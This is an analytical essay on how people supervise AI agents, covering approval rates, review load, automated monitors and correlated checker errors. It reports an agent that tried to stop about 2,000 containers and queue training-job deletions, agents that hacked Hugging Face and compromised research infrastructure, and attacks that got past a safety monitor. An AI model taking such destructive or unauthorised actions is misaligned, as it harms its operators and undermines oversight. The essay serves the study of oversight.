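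OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents by their working time. By mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent time, which could come from one agent running day and night or 25 agents running for an hour each.

Anthropic released self-reported figures about its own agents in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour. Someone supervising ten such agents would have eight seconds for each decision. Anthropic would need about 17,000 people working full time to approve the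 whole billion at ten seconds each.

A more useful measure than agents per person is the share of the supervisor's time that the agents' actions take up:

load = agents × actions per hour × share a person must examine × hours per examination

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8 per cent of the actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the supervisor of ten agents examined only those actions, they would have 3.6 to review an hour. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 60 per cent of the supervisor's time.

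Even this measure leaves out how much damage one action can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop the programs in about 2,000 containers at once. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. A limit on how many machines one command can affect would have helped, but a limit on the number of agents would not, because there was only one session.

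Unlike a drone in the air, a software agent can usually pause for hours with little harm, even if an outage leaves thousands of agents waiting for human help at once. Engineers can also undo most changes to code, though they can't undo a leak, such as an agent posting a password on a public website.

### Approving, interrupting and sampling

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not show that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they were willing to object when they could judge a whole plan.

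To test how well people check single commands, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's watchers also got worse with time, but they had almost nothing to respond to, whereas the testers had to answer many requests, nearly all of which should have been approved.

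The testers weren't risking their own projects, so people may be more careful in real work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with its own automated check. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in real work, they would still miss more than half.

Many users have stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore produce very little checking.

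Alternatively, the supervisor can let an agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Like other monitoring, this works only if the supervisor can see the mistake and stop the agent before the harm is done. Someone watching one agent make 45 decisions an hour has 80 seconds for each. With ten such agents, the supervisor has eight seconds per decision, so interruption protects mainly against harm that builds up slowly, such as an afternoon's work in the wrong direction.

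Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards does not prevent errors by itself, but it can show how often agents fail without anyone noticing. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence requires reviewing 30,000 decisions and finding no errors, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds each. Ruling out a rate above one in a million requires three million. The main constraint is the number of reviewers, because Anthropic's agents made three million decisions in a little over two hours, while one person working full time would need about four years to read them.

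The three methods work best on different actions. It makes sense for a person to approve the few irreversible actions, watch agents doing unfamiliar work, and review a random sample of everything else.

### How supervision changes with experience

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5 per cent of turns among those with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

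Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring and intervening. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people paid no more attention, because users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused. Not all the interruptions were corrections. In 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

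The experienced users may also have been more willing from the start to let an agent run. They were heavy users, since anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Hospitals do the opposite and supervise a trainee more closely when a case is difficult. One reason may be that complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. Another may be that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, also give them harder tasks.

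Claude's own questions make up for some of this. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be asking at the right moments. Questions also don't help with silent failures, where Claude carries on with a mistaken idea of what the user wants.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so growing trust probably explains part of it. Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, much as Olsen and Wood's participants returned to their robots too soon. It adds that between August and December, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per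 session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

The company recommends against laws that require a person to approve every action, and its test of the 1,053 testers supports that advice. A regulator that followed it would still need a different requirement, such as a minimum catch rate for planted faults.

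### Work that agents lead and the help they still need

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. On Anthropic's scale, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1 per cent in February 2026, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent in March. Anthropic calculated the figure from internal records, including staff messages, and found no area of this work in which Claude operated fully autonomously. The figure measures how much direction people give, which can change greatly even if the number of agents per person stays the same.

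Agents still often need help on long tasks. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This result comes from an automatic classifier and covers only tasks with a clear outcome. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, but the result also leaves out tasks that failed because nobody intervened.

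A person would need four to eight hours for each of these tasks, but an agent may be much faster. Suppose agents finish each task in one hour and half of the tasks need one intervention. Someone supervising twenty agents would face ten interventions an hour. If it takes ten minutes to understand each problem and redirect the agent, that is 100 minutes of work every hour. Twelve agents would keep the person busy for the whole hour, and about eight would keep the load below 70 per cent. If agents were faster, a person could supervise fewer of them, because each would reach its next problem sooner.

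### Review as the bottleneck

People supervise coding agents mostly by reviewing their work before it is used. A colleague reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in accepted changes, within a year.

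The average active developer went from 21.2 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI was not responsible for all of the increase. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The company's total number of changes grew more, to 3.1 times the baseline, because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

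| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful reading apparently stayed about the same, and the extra changes got quick approvals or went to software. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total volume tripled.

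Quality did not visibly suffer. The proportion of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out a slow decline, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. The company was also unusual in having no limit on its spending on AI tools, so firms with tighter budgets may see smaller gains.

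Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes written without AI. For contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators", the figure fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. That drop is a fairer measure of what changed than the gap from 80 per cent, part of which comes from who these contributors are.

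### Machines that check machines

Software can check agents' work when people can't read all of it. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), and it worked equally well in long sessions. The company does not report a false-alarm rate for the test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The check is more selective in ordinary use, and at Gusto, a payroll software company, it refused something in about a tenth of sessions.

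Anthropic also uses software to select what its human supervisors see. Mint reports that, according to the company, a monitor checks every agent action before it happens and blocked one in 47,000 in August, or about 21,000 actions. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. One employee could probably read 50 transcripts in a week and would then be the last human check on 30,000 agents. The safety of this arrangement depends almost entirely on whether the software picks the right 50, which the company could test by having people read some of the transcripts that were not flagged.

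The main objection is that a machine may make the same errors as the machine it checks. An agent might mistake a live customer database for a test copy because of a misleading file name, and a checker built on the same model could misread the name in the same way.

Suppose agents attempt something dangerous once in every 10,000 actions, and a checker misses 11 per cent of these attempts. If the checker's errors are independent of the agents', about one action in 91,000 is dangerous and gets through. A second checker, equally accurate and also independent, would reduce that to about one in 830,000. Now suppose half of the dangerous actions come from a misunderstanding that the agent and both checkers share, so neither checker catches them. About one action in 18,000 is then dangerous and gets through with one checker, and about one in 20,000 with two, so the second checker adds almost no protection.

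Anthropic's test could not have detected this problem, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands. A checker that is good at spotting someone else's bad commands may still miss those it would have chosen itself. A better test would use mistakes that agents had really made. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports something closer to that. A Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a study of past incidents found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had all passed the checks used at the time, so catching a third is an improvement, although the reviewer would have missed the rest.

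Human approval is not necessarily an independent check either, because people can miss the same commands as the software. The testers rejected 15 per cent of the commands that the software blocked but 5 per cent of those it missed. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Adding a person's approval to the automated check would have reduced the number missed from 116 to 110.

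Better information can help a checker more than a second opinion can. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created attacks that got past Anthropic's check. Anthropic then gave the check more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The Patriot crews lacked this kind of independent information. Fixed limits on access are a stronger safeguard still. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, even if every model involved approves the deletion.

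Claude Code narrows an agent's autonomy when Anthropic's check refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. It then goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Stopping an agent that keeps running into refusals is sensible, but people are worst at reviewing actions one at a time. It would probably be better to show the user the agent's whole plan, since users reject plans far more often than single actions.

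### How OpenAI restored its agents in stages

Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident, in July 2026, showed that many agents can fail together. Adding supervisors one at a time would have been far too slow, and OpenAI began by switching systems off.

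On 20 July it shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls while engineers tested the environments and extended their monitoring. Until 6 August, it used most of the computing power for experiments with Astra, its most capable model, to test the new safeguards.

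On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then allowed it to run only in research environments with higher security, although the staged return was already under way. This process was close to how a stage gate should work, because the first permitted activity tested the safeguards, different kinds of work returned under different conditions, and OpenAI tightened the conditions again in response to new evidence. But OpenAI gives no thresholds for any step, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it required before moving on.

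The restrictions also shifted work to other models. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. A company that restricts its riskiest agents should therefore expect its other agents to do more work, and check beforehand that it has enough people and monitoring for them.
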